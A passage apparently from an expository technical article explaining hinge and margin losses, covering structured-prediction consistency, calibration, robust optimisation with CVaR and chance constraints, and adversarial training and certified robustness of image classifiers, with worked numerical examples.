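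Grades on a scale have this property. Suppose the three classes above are grades 1, 2 and 3, and the error is the difference between the guessed and true grades. Grade 2 is now the best guess, with an expected error of 0.7, against 0.9 for grade 1 and 1.1 for grade 3. The expected margin-rescaled loss is 1.7 when the scores are equal and reaches its minimum of 1.4 when grade 2 leads both others by 1. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved that the method works for every distance measured along a tree. The number of wrong letters, which Taskar and colleagues used as the error measure in their handwriting experiments, lacks this property because no letter lies between a, b and c.

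### Repairs and what they cost

Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, changed how the loss counts a rival's errors. The usual loss compares each rival with the one label in the training example. Their loss takes the worst probability distribution over answers and counts the smallest expected error any single guess could achieve against it. In the three-class example with all-or-nothing errors, this loss is ⅔ when the scores are equal and 0.6 when class 1 leads by 1, so minimising it ranks class 1, the best answer, first.

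Minimising the new loss provably always leads to the lowest expected error. For single labels, the excess error is at most the number of classes times the excess loss. For an eight-letter word judged letter by letter, the factor is 26 rather than 209 billion, the number of possible spellings. However, the new loss no longer bounds the error from above at its natural scale, and each training step requires a harder search.

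The practical gain was small. Across 18 datasets, the new method had a lower test error than the ordinary margin method on 11, the same error on 4 and a higher error on 3. The error in recognising single letters fell from 14.6% to 13.5%. On handwritten words, both methods had an error of 16.2%, even though the theory predicts problems for the ordinary method. A likely reason is that the failure only arises when the right answer is uncertain, and most handwritten letters are fairly unambiguous.

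A loss can also be impractical even when minimising it leads to the right answer in principle. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, studied a squared loss that works for every error measure and calculated how close to its minimum training has to get. Suppose each answer consists of 20 yes-or-no labels, giving about a million possible answers, and we want an expected error within 0.1 of the best. If a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, the expected loss may have to be within about 0.000000002 of its minimum. If errors are counted label by label and the scores are also built up label by label, within 0.00006 is enough. Osokin and colleagues conclude that a loss with the wrong minimiser can sometimes be the better choice, if training with it gets reasonably close to the best error much faster.

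Smooth losses avoid the hinge's problem by estimating probabilities first. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019) develops this approach for rankings, graded labels and other outputs. Smooth losses usually have only a squared guarantee, which is weaker than a linear one. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs smooth losses that are straight near zero, like the hinge, and proves a linear guarantee for both ordinary classes and structured outputs. The structured result again assumes that the model can assign any scores.

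### A hinge score is not a probability

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probability. The hinge loss isn't one. These are the scores that minimise three losses, from formulas that Zhang lists:

| Probability of +1 | Hinge | Squared hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
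| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

You can recover the probability from the last two columns, but the hinge column shows only whether it is above or below one half. Zhang considers this a significant disadvantage, because many applications need to know how confident a prediction is. One example is Cortes and Vapnik's method for digits, which trains a separate classifier for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each classifier's ideal score is −1, so the scores don't show which class is most likely.

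The logistic loss has its own weakness, because its scores must grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Zhang imagines a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. One model predicts heads with certainty, and another gives heads a 10% chance. The first is far closer to the truth, but a single tail makes its logarithmic loss infinite, so the second has the lower loss. The squared hinge recovers probabilities without extreme scores, but it has the weaker guarantee on errors.

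The margin of a safety classifier trained with a hinge loss doesn't measure risk. If +1 means harmful, a request with a 51% chance of being harmful and one with a 99% chance have the same ideal score. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, and their higher scores may well go with higher risk, but this needs to be checked on labelled data. Moving the cut-off also doesn't reliably produce a classifier that flags every request with at least a 5% chance of harm. A better way is to weight missed harm 19 times as heavily as false alarms during training. In the two-class calculation, the ideal score then switches from −1 to 1 at η = 1/(1 + 19), which is 5%.

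The same applies to a hinge on the gap between two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe response in one pair, and 99% prefer it in another. The expected loss for a hinge with target γ is lowest at a gap of γ for both pairs. With DPO's logistic loss, the expected loss is lowest when βρ is 0.41 for the first pair and 4.60 for the second.

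## What robust optimisation proves: worst cases and tail risk

The bounds on new data in the previous section assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A spammer who rewrites messages to get past a filter breaks that assumption on purpose. Robust optimisation does without it. It starts from a set of disturbances that might occur and looks for the decision whose worst result over that set is best:

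minimise, over decisions, the largest loss that any allowed disturbance can cause

Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, defines robust optimisation for optimisation problems with uncertain data in general. For example, the decision could be the design of a bridge and the disturbance its load. For a classifier, the decision is the choice of weights and the disturbance is a change to the inputs. The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely each disturbance is. Its guarantee covers every disturbance in a specified set, but doesn't extend to disturbances outside that set.

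### A linear classifier and its worst disturbance

Take a linear classifier with score s(x) = w·x + b, and let someone add a disturbance δ to the input. The score changes by w·δ. If δ may have a size of at most ε, the margin can fall by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights: the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has size 1. A smaller margin never reduces the hinge loss, so the disturbance that cuts the margin most also does the most damage:

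worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖\*)

The dual norm depends on how we measure the size of a disturbance. If each coordinate may move by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the worst disturbance for a point labelled +1 lowers the first coordinate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the point had a margin of 1.2, its hinge loss was zero before the disturbance. The worst disturbance reduces the margin to 0.9 and raises the loss to 0.1.

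If the limit of 0.1 applies to the straight-line distance instead, the dual norm of the weight vector is its ordinary length, √5, or about 2.24. The margin then falls only to 0.98, because the disturbance can no longer change both coordinates by 0.1 at once.

The same calculation gives a certificate that the point's prediction can't change until the cut reaches 1.2, which takes a disturbance of 0.4 per coordinate. The certificate is exact because the score is linear, so one direction is the worst for every point with the same label. In a neural network, the worst direction differs from point to point and is hard to find. Adversarial training and certified classifiers have to deal with this.

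### Why a penalty on the weights is a kind of robustness

Support vector machines already contain a norm of the weights, which Boser and colleagues introduced to widen the gap between the classes. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the same term protects against a particular set of disturbances. In their setting, an adversary may move all the training points but has a single budget c for the sum of the distances. The worst-case problem then has the same solutions as

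minimise c‖w‖\* + sum of all max(0, 1 − marginᵢ)

The proof relies on the hinge's constant slope. Moving a point raises its loss by at most the distance moved times ‖w‖\*, so the whole budget can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖\*. To reach that maximum, the adversary needs a point already on the sloping part of the hinge. If no plane separates the data, every plane leaves at least one point on the wrong side, and the adversary can use the entire budget on that point.

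For example, let ‖w‖\* be 2 and c be 0.2, and let three points have margins of 3, 1.5 and −0.5. Only the third has a nonzero loss, which is 1.5. Moving it by 0.2 raises the loss to 1.9, which equals 0.2 × 2 + 1.5. Moving the second point instead would cut its margin to 1.1, leaving its loss at zero. If the third point also had a margin of 1.5, the worst-case loss would be zero, but the formula would give 0.4. So when a plane can separate the data, the penalised objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss but may exceed it. Separable data is common with kernels, since some of the most popular ones can separate almost any training set.

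The theorem uses the norm ‖w‖, whereas Cortes and Vapnik's objective uses ½‖w‖². Xu and colleagues note that the two versions give the same classifiers once the trade-off parameter is adjusted. Comparing slopes at the solution gives c = ‖w‖/C, so the size of the protected set is known only after training. For example, a machine trained with C = 10 that ends up with ‖w‖ = 2 was trained to withstand a total disturbance of 0.2.

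With 1,000 training points, a total budget of 0.2 allows each point to move by only 0.0002 on average. If each point could move by 0.2 independently, the total could reach 200. Earlier work on robust classification used sets that allow this independent movement. Xu and colleagues argue that such sets are too cautious for ordinary noise, because it rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once. The more cautious set is the right one when an attacker can alter every message.

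The two sets nevertheless lead to the same family of planes. Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2017) proved this for data that no plane separates in *Soft Margin Support Vector Classification as Buffered Probability Minimization*. Each training point has an influence between 0 and 1 in the solution, which is 0 for points well on the correct side. Training with a shared budget c gives the same plane as letting each point move separately by up to c divided by the sum of these influences. If c is 0.2 and the influences add up to 50, each point may move by up to 0.004.

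Both results are about the total loss on the training set. They show that the chosen plane is the best available one against the stated disturbances, but it may still be poor and may misclassify some points even when they are not disturbed.

Xu and colleagues also use the equivalence to choose the penalty. An ordinary squared-length penalty protects equally in all directions. If one measurement is much noisier than another, a norm that reflects this should work better. If the noise distribution is known, one can choose c so that the total disturbance stays below c 95% of the time. The penalised objective is then an upper bound on the loss under the real noise, with 95% probability. They suggest estimating the noise by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

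A similar idea gives a new proof that support vector machines generalise. Xu and colleagues pair each test example with a nearby training example that has the same label, so that the test set becomes a slightly disturbed training set. With enough data from a single source, nearly every example can be paired. However, the proof can require a great deal of data, because it divides the input space into small cells and its bound is useful only when there are more examples than cells. With ten measurements between 0 and 1 and a pairing distance of 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ cells for each label.

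### The average of the worst outcomes

Planning for the worst case can be wasteful if that case is extremely unlikely. When probabilities are available, one can limit the bad tail of the distribution instead. For example, suppose ten equally likely losses are seven zeros, 1, 4 and 10. Their mean is 1.5 and their maximum is 10. The worst fifth, 4 and 10, averages 7.

This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at a tail share of α = 0.2. It comes from finance, where the costs are losses on a portfolio. The older measure in finance is value at risk, or VaR, the lowest level that costs stay at or below with probability 1 − α. Here the VaR is 1, since eight of the ten costs are 1 or less. If the cost of 10 became 1,000, the VaR would still be 1, but the CVaR would be 502.

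Computing CVaR seems to require sorting the outcomes first, and the order changes whenever the decision changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided this with a hinge:

CVaR = minimum over t of [t + (1/α) · average of max(0, cost − t)]

For the ten costs, 1/α is 5:

| t | Average of max(0, cost − t) | t + 5 × average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
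| 1 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term and reduces the excess of every cost above t by up to 1. With a weight of 5, the sum falls as long as more than a fifth of the costs lie above t. It therefore reaches its minimum of 7 at t = 1, which is the VaR, and stays at 7 until t = 4. CVaR is thus a threshold penalty in which the optimiser also chooses the threshold.

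The decision and t can be optimised together. If each cost is a convex function of the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. With a sample of outcomes and linear costs, the joint problem becomes a linear program with one slack variable per outcome, as in Bennett and Mangasarian's method for separating two groups. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that for normally distributed losses and a binding requirement on the average return, minimising CVaR gives the same portfolio as minimising the variance. When the tail has a different shape, minimising CVaR can lead to a different decision than minimising the variance.

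Their original proof assumed that costs vary continuously. They later extended the theory to discrete outcomes like these ten in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the tail can then include only part of an outcome's probability. The worst 15% of our costs includes all of the 10 and half of the 4, so the CVaR is (0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 4)/0.15 = 8.

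A limit on CVaR partly prevents the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues found in average costs. In their example with costs of −10 and 5, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5, because the very safe response isn't in the tail and can't offset the harmful one. Compensation can still happen inside the tail. If a tenth of the responses have a cost of 5, another tenth have a cost of −6 and the rest have lower costs, the worst fifth averages −0.5 and meets a limit of zero.

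CVaR is also harder to estimate than an average. The worst 1% of 1,000 samples is only ten samples, so one extreme value can change the result considerably. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may do worse than VaR on new data when the model of the tail is poor, because VaR ignores the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. But ignoring that part is dangerous if it contains the disasters.

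### A limit on how often costs are too high

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding a threshold rather than the size of the excess. With a threshold L, it requires

probability(cost > L) ≤ α

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe two obstacles to solving these problems. The probability that a constraint holds can be very hard to compute, even for a simple linear constraint with random coefficients. The decisions that satisfy the chance constraint may also not form a convex set, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution.

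One way around the first obstacle is to draw random scenarios and require the decision to meet the limit in every one. This method needs only samples from the distribution, but it needs a lot of them. For a convex problem with 200 decision variables, a 1% risk and 99% confidence, the formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote gives 285,063 scenarios. The number grows in proportion to the number of variables.

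The hinge offers a way round the second obstacle. For any t below L,

probability(cost > L) ≤ average of max(0, cost − t)/(L − t)

The fraction on the right is never negative, and it is more than 1 whenever the cost exceeds L, so its average can't be smaller than the probability. With L = 5, one of the ten costs is above L, so the true frequency is 0.1. With t = 0, the cost of 10 counts as 2, the cost of 4 as 0.8 and the cost of 1 as 0.2. These add up to 3, and averaging over the ten costs gives a bound of 0.3. Any t from 0 to 1 gives this bound, which is the lowest possible. At t = 4, the bound is 0.6.

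The number 0.3 is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold, since the worst three costs, 10, 4 and 1, average 5. Norton and colleagues call this share the "buffered probability of exceedance". It follows that the best hinge bound is at most α exactly when the CVaR at tail share α is at most L. Nemirovski and Shapiro proved this equivalence, so limiting the hinge bound on a frequency is the same constraint as limiting tail risk with CVaR.

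Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex function would give a better bound. A suitable function must be nonnegative, equal 1 at the threshold and rise beyond it. Because it is convex, it lies on or above its tangent line at the threshold. It therefore lies on or above the larger of that line and zero, which is a hinge, so replacing the function with this hinge never loosens the bound.

An exponential function is a common alternative, and its best bound for the ten costs is about 0.65. But its average is easier to compute when the cost is a sum of independent random terms, because it splits into a product of simple averages. Nemirovski and Shapiro knew of no efficient way to compute the hinge's average even in that case, so they built most of their paper on exponentials.

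### What the caution costs

The hinge bound is cautious for two reasons. It charges something for costs just below the threshold, and it charges more than 1 for costs far above it. To see the effect of the second, change only the largest of the ten costs:

| Largest cost | True frequency above 5 | Best hinge bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the last row the mean of all ten costs is above 5, so the bound is useless.

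Now suppose the rule allows costs above 5 up to 20% of the time. The original ten costs satisfy it, since only one of the ten exceeds 5, but a method based on the hinge bound rejects them. To pass, the largest cost would have to fall from 10 to 6, which wouldn't change how often costs exceed 5. An optimiser that uses the bound may therefore give up useful decisions to reduce the size of large costs, which the rule doesn't limit.

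Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the rule. If a cost of 6 and a cost of 100 are equally bad, as when a part either breaks or holds, the extra caution is wasted. Severity usually matters for harmful responses, so a limit on the average of the worst cases may be closer to what people want than a limit on how often they occur.

Several newer methods aim to recover the objective value lost because the CVaR approximation is conservative. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) sets a target for the objective, minimises the average excess over the threshold, and then checks the true frequency of violations instead of a bound on it. If the frequency is acceptable, the process repeats with a more ambitious target. For convex constraints, the result is provably at least as good as the CVaR approximation's.

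*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) multiplies the excess in each scenario by a positive number, which changes the bound but not whether a violation occurred. In our example, the largest cost exceeds the threshold by 5. If we multiply that excess by 0.1 and leave the others alone, the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The tighter bound is less informative about severity, and choosing the multipliers together with the decision generally makes the problem non-convex again.

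### Support vector machines as tail-risk minimisers

These results apply to classifiers if we define a point's cost as its distance from the plane, negative on the correct side and positive on the wrong side. A point 2 units inside the correct side then has a cost of −2, and a point 1 unit on the wrong side has a cost of 1.

The ν-support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 2000, replaces the weight C with a number ν between 0 and 1 and learns the margin target ρ instead of fixing it at 1. In an extended version the weight vector has length 1, so margins are distances, and training solves

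minimise −νρ + average of max(0, ρ − margin)

If t = −ρ and cost is the negative of the margin, the objective is ν times the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with α = ν. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008) used this substitution in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization* to show that the extended machine minimises CVaR exactly. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.1, it finds the plane that maximises the average distance of the 100 worst-classified points, whereas the original machine of Boser and colleagues maximises the distance of the worst point.

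The problem is convex only when the minimum CVaR is negative, meaning that the worst-classified share lies on the right side of the plane on average. Longer weight vectors would then improve the objective, so it is enough to limit their length to at most 1, which gives a convex set. For smaller ν the worst points are mostly errors. Shrinking the weights towards zero would then lower the objective without improving the classifier, so the training has to exclude short weight vectors. This leaves a hole in the middle of the allowed set, which is therefore not convex. Takeda and Sugiyama give an algorithm that still finds the global minimum in a finite number of steps.

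In the convex case, they also prove that the error rate on new data is at most ν plus a term that shrinks with more training examples and a more negative CVaR. Like the earlier margin bounds, this bound assumes independent examples from a single source.

The ordinary hinge loss can also be read as a measure of tail risk. Subtract each of the ten costs from 5 and treat the results as distances from a plane: seven points are at 5, one at 4, one at 1, and one at −5, on the wrong side, so the error rate is 10%. The smallest average hinge loss we can get by rescaling the weights is 0.3, the same as the best hinge bound above. This is also the share of points in the worst three, whose average distance is zero. Norton and colleagues proved that when no plane separates the data, even the full objective of a support vector machine with a plain norm, divided by the number of examples, is a buffered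 probability of this kind.

This can be useful when one type of error matters more than another. Neyman–Pearson classification aims to minimise one error rate while keeping the other below a limit, for example to reduce false alarms while missing at most 5% of harmful requests. *Error control and Neyman–Pearson classification with buffered probability and support vectors* replaces the error rates with buffered probabilities and proves that the resulting large-margin classifier is an optimal convex approximation. The hinge bound is still conservative, so the classifier may raise more false alarms than the limit requires.

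### When the probabilities are uncertain

CVaR and chance constraints need a probability distribution, but the ten costs may be only a sample from one. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the theory for many choices of this set.

CVaR is itself an example. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of the ten costs, but can't raise any of them by more than a factor of 5. Each probability starts at 0.1, so it can rise to at most 0.5. The worst choice puts 0.5 on the cost of 10 and 0.5 on the cost of 4, which gives an average of 7, equal to the CVaR at α = 0.2. A limit on this CVaR therefore also limits the average cost under every change within this rule, but it gives no protection against an outcome that isn't on the list.

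Wasserstein sets allow the outcomes themselves to move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other. If the cost of 10 rises to 12, the average movement over ten outcomes is 0.2. The mean also rises by 0.2, but the CVaR rises from 7 to 8, because it averages only the worst fifth of outcomes, and an increase there raises it five times as much as the mean. The frequency of costs above 5 is even more sensitive. An average movement of just over 0.1 can lift the cost of 4 past the threshold and double the frequency from 0.1 to 0.2.

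For a linear classifier whose inputs can move anywhere while the labels stay fixed, the worst average hinge loss within a Wasserstein distance r is the ordinary average plus r‖w‖\*. Xu and colleagues have the same formula, but theirs requires data that no plane can separate. That condition is unnecessary here because the adversary can split a point's probability and move a tiny part of it far enough to reach the sloping part of the hinge.

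Chance constraints have similar extensions. Nemirovski and Shapiro require their limit to hold for every distribution in a given set, provided the random terms are independent. *ALSO-X#* (2023) does the same for Wasserstein sets and proves that its approximation is never worse than the one from CVaR. In both cases someone must choose the size of the set, which may miss the real distribution if it is too small and can leave no acceptable decision if it is very large.

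### From portfolios to language models

All these theorems assume that the cost is a known function. A portfolio's loss can be calculated from the prices, but the cost of a chatbot's response is estimated by a trained network. If that network gives a score of 0 to a response whose real cost is 20, the true mean of our ten costs is 3.5 rather than 1.5, and the true CVaR is 15 rather than 7. A distributionally robust method that uses a small set of distributions around the recorded costs wouldn't cover such an error.

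Rockafellar and Uryasev's model also assumes that the investor's portfolio doesn't affect the distribution of returns. But a language model produces the responses on which its cost is measured, so each training step changes their distribution. A tail estimate from an earlier version of the model may therefore be wrong for the current one, and methods that put CVaR limits into RLHF have to keep drawing new responses.

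The cost of a neural network's output isn't a convex function of its weights, so training may stop at a solution far from the best, and this theory gives no bound on how far. The hinge bound on a frequency doesn't require this convexity, because its proof uses only the shape of the hinge. However a model was trained, the average of max(0, cost − t)/(L − t) over the real distribution of prompts and responses is at least the share of costs above L.

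## Adversarial training and certified classifiers

The formula for a linear classifier's worst-case hinge loss doesn't carry over to deep networks, where the most damaging direction changes from one input to the next. Take a tiny network with one input x and the score

s(x) = 1 − 10 · max(0, x − 0.05)

At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is zero, so the linear formula predicts that small changes to x have no effect. But at x = 0.2 the score is −0.5, so the classifier's prediction has flipped.

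An image classifier's input has thousands of dimensions, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter the predicted class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training makes such examples harder to find. A certified classifier comes with a proof, for particular inputs, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the input.

### Training on the worst change an attack can find

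Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took their objective from robust optimisation:

minimise, over the network's weights, the average of (the largest loss that any allowed change to the example can cause)

The inner maximisation searches for the version of each training example that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to ε, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. A limit in the ℓ2 norm restricts the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

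Their attack starts from a random allowed change and follows the slope of the loss uphill. In the tiny network, an attack that starts at x = 0 finds no slope and stops. A random start between −0.2 and 0.2 has a 37.5% chance of landing on the sloping part, so the chance that ten starts all miss it is about 1%. Nobody can calculate such a probability for a real image classifier. Mądry and colleagues instead ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack based on slopes alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

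If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But training measures the loss only at the changes the attack finds, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss. A low adversarial training loss therefore suggests robustness but doesn't prove it, and later tests can only lower the estimated robustness.

Such tests have often greatly lowered a defence's reported accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every entry. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets an attack change each colour value in a pixel by up to eight steps on the usual 255-step scale. The network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04% under these attacks, close to the 46% they reported. Three other published defences score below 0.3%. The measured accuracy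 of one of the strongest entries fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when evaluators used an attack better suited to its design.

### Two ways to use the margin

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second penalises the largest difference an attack can find between the predictions for the original image and a changed version of it. The second term doesn't use the label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the image whether or not the prediction is right.

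Max-margin adversarial training, by Ding and colleagues, puts a hinge on distance. Let d be the distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest point where the prediction becomes wrong. The penalty is

max(0, d_max − d)

With a target d_max of 12/255, an image whose distance d from the decision boundary is 5/255 has a penalty of 7/255, and one at 20/255 has none. Misclassified images get an ordinary loss instead. The method has to estimate d with an attack, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound on d. The estimated penalty can therefore be too small but not too large, the same one-sided error as in ordinary adversarial training.

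On RobustBench, TRADES scores 53.08% and max-margin training scores 41.44%. TRADES used the same architecture as the network that scored 44.04%, with a slightly smaller ε, so those two scores are fairly comparable. The max-margin entry is a much smaller network, so we can infer little about the hinge itself from its score.

### Bounding the loss from above

Certified training replaces the attack with a lower bound on the margin that holds for every allowed perturbation. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Suppose a network computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), its margin is 1 − h₁ − h₂, and x can range from −0.6 to 0.6. Both h₁ and h₂ can reach 0.6, so the method subtracts 0.6 twice and gets a bound of −0.2. The lowest margin the network can actually reach is 0.4, because h₁ and h₂ can't be positive at the same time.

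| Method | Lowest margin | Hinge loss: max(0, 1 − margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that stops at x = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| True worst case | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | 1.2 |

A lower bound above zero would prove that the prediction can't change. Here the intervals give a lower bound of −0.2, so they don't prove that the prediction is safe, even though it is.

Wong and Kolter's 2018 method uses a tighter convex relaxation, which encloses all the outputs the network can reach in a convex set. In the example, the relaxation gives upper bounds of 0.5x + 0.3 for h₁ and −0.5x + 0.3 for h₂. These bounds add up to 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.4, which is its true minimum. In larger networks the convex set usually contains some outputs that can't occur, which makes the bound on the margin too low. An exact answer requires a search whose running time can grow exponentially. The problem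 is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with loose intervals has consistently worked better than training with tighter bounds, contrary to what one would expect. One explanation they cite is that tighter relaxations make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

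Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so the best recent methods combine the two kinds of loss:

(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval loss

With α = 0.2, the combined loss in the example is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.48, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.6. It is therefore not an upper bound, and a low value does not guarantee robustness. That guarantee comes entirely from a verifier, a program that checks the trained network on one input at a time. Melis and colleagues instead use the attack term to train the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points compared with matching the teacher's internal features.

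### A certificate from the score gap

A different kind of certificate needs only one run of the network, provided its Lipschitz constant L is known. This is a limit on how much the network can magnify a change. If the input moves by a distance ε, the list of class scores moves by at most Lε. For ℓ2 distances the argument goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and let M be the gap between the highest score and the second highest.
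2. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts. A total movement of Lε allows Lε/√2 for each, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · Lε.
3. If M is larger than √2 · Lε, the top class stays on top after every change of size ε or less. The certified radius is therefore M/(√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. At ε = 36/255 (about 0.14), a common test distance, the gap has to exceed 0.2.

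The proof covers every change within the radius, including those that no attack has found. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, because a confidently wrong network can give the same wrong prediction throughout the radius. Certified robust accuracy is therefore the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified at the chosen ε.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a certificate of this kind in 2017 from the largest slope of the difference between two class scores. In 2018 Tsuzuku and colleagues built the required gap into training, with a smooth loss that first subtracts it from the correct class's score. Brau and colleagues also give the hinge version, in which M is the correct score minus the highest wrong one:

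loss = max(0, √2 · Lε − M)

The loss reaches zero once the image is certified at ε.

### What the training supplies and what the check supplies

The hinge above only helps if L is small and proven to be valid. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid L, but often one too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each magnify changes by up to 2 give L = 1,024, and a score gap of 5 then certifies a radius of only 0.003.

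Certified networks therefore use layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, often built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. An early design, Parseval Networks, added a penalty for non-orthogonal weights to the training loss. This penalty competes with the classification loss, and in practice the weights end up only approximately orthogonal, which breaks the strict bound. Later designs compute each matrix with a formula that keeps the constant within the limit, or use training steps that keep the matrices orthogonal.

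In these later designs, the architecture fixes L, the training loss widens the gaps, and the final check divides the gap by L. A poor loss would give tiny radii, but they would still be valid. A large gap doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues show a standard network with a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, and changing the image by about 0.07 is enough to remove that margin. A network with L = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

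The check can also fail, because it is a computer program. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference software for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at ε = 1.58, even though adversarial examples were widespread within that distance. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate whose proof assumes exact arithmetic.

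Randomised smoothing works with any classifier and doesn't need its Lipschitz constant. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote. For noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes under noise, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Since the probabilities are estimates from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and higher confidence takes more runs of the network.

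### How robust the best classifiers are

*LiST* (2026) points out that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. These bounds can be very close. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 with 32.24% provable accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly.

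The strongest certified results in the table come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled networks with L = 1 to up to two billion parameters. The attack result is the best on RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate |
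| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Certificate |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Certificate |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certificate |

The certified 81.7% covers a different set of image changes than the adversarial training results, so it doesn't show that certificates have overtaken adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 limit of 36/255. But the ℓ2 limit allows a single number to change by 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, so a result for one norm doesn't carry over directly to the other.

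The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so the network for ε = 1 had to learn much larger gaps. Requiring this wider margin lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 16 points, and stricter thresholds often have a similar effect.

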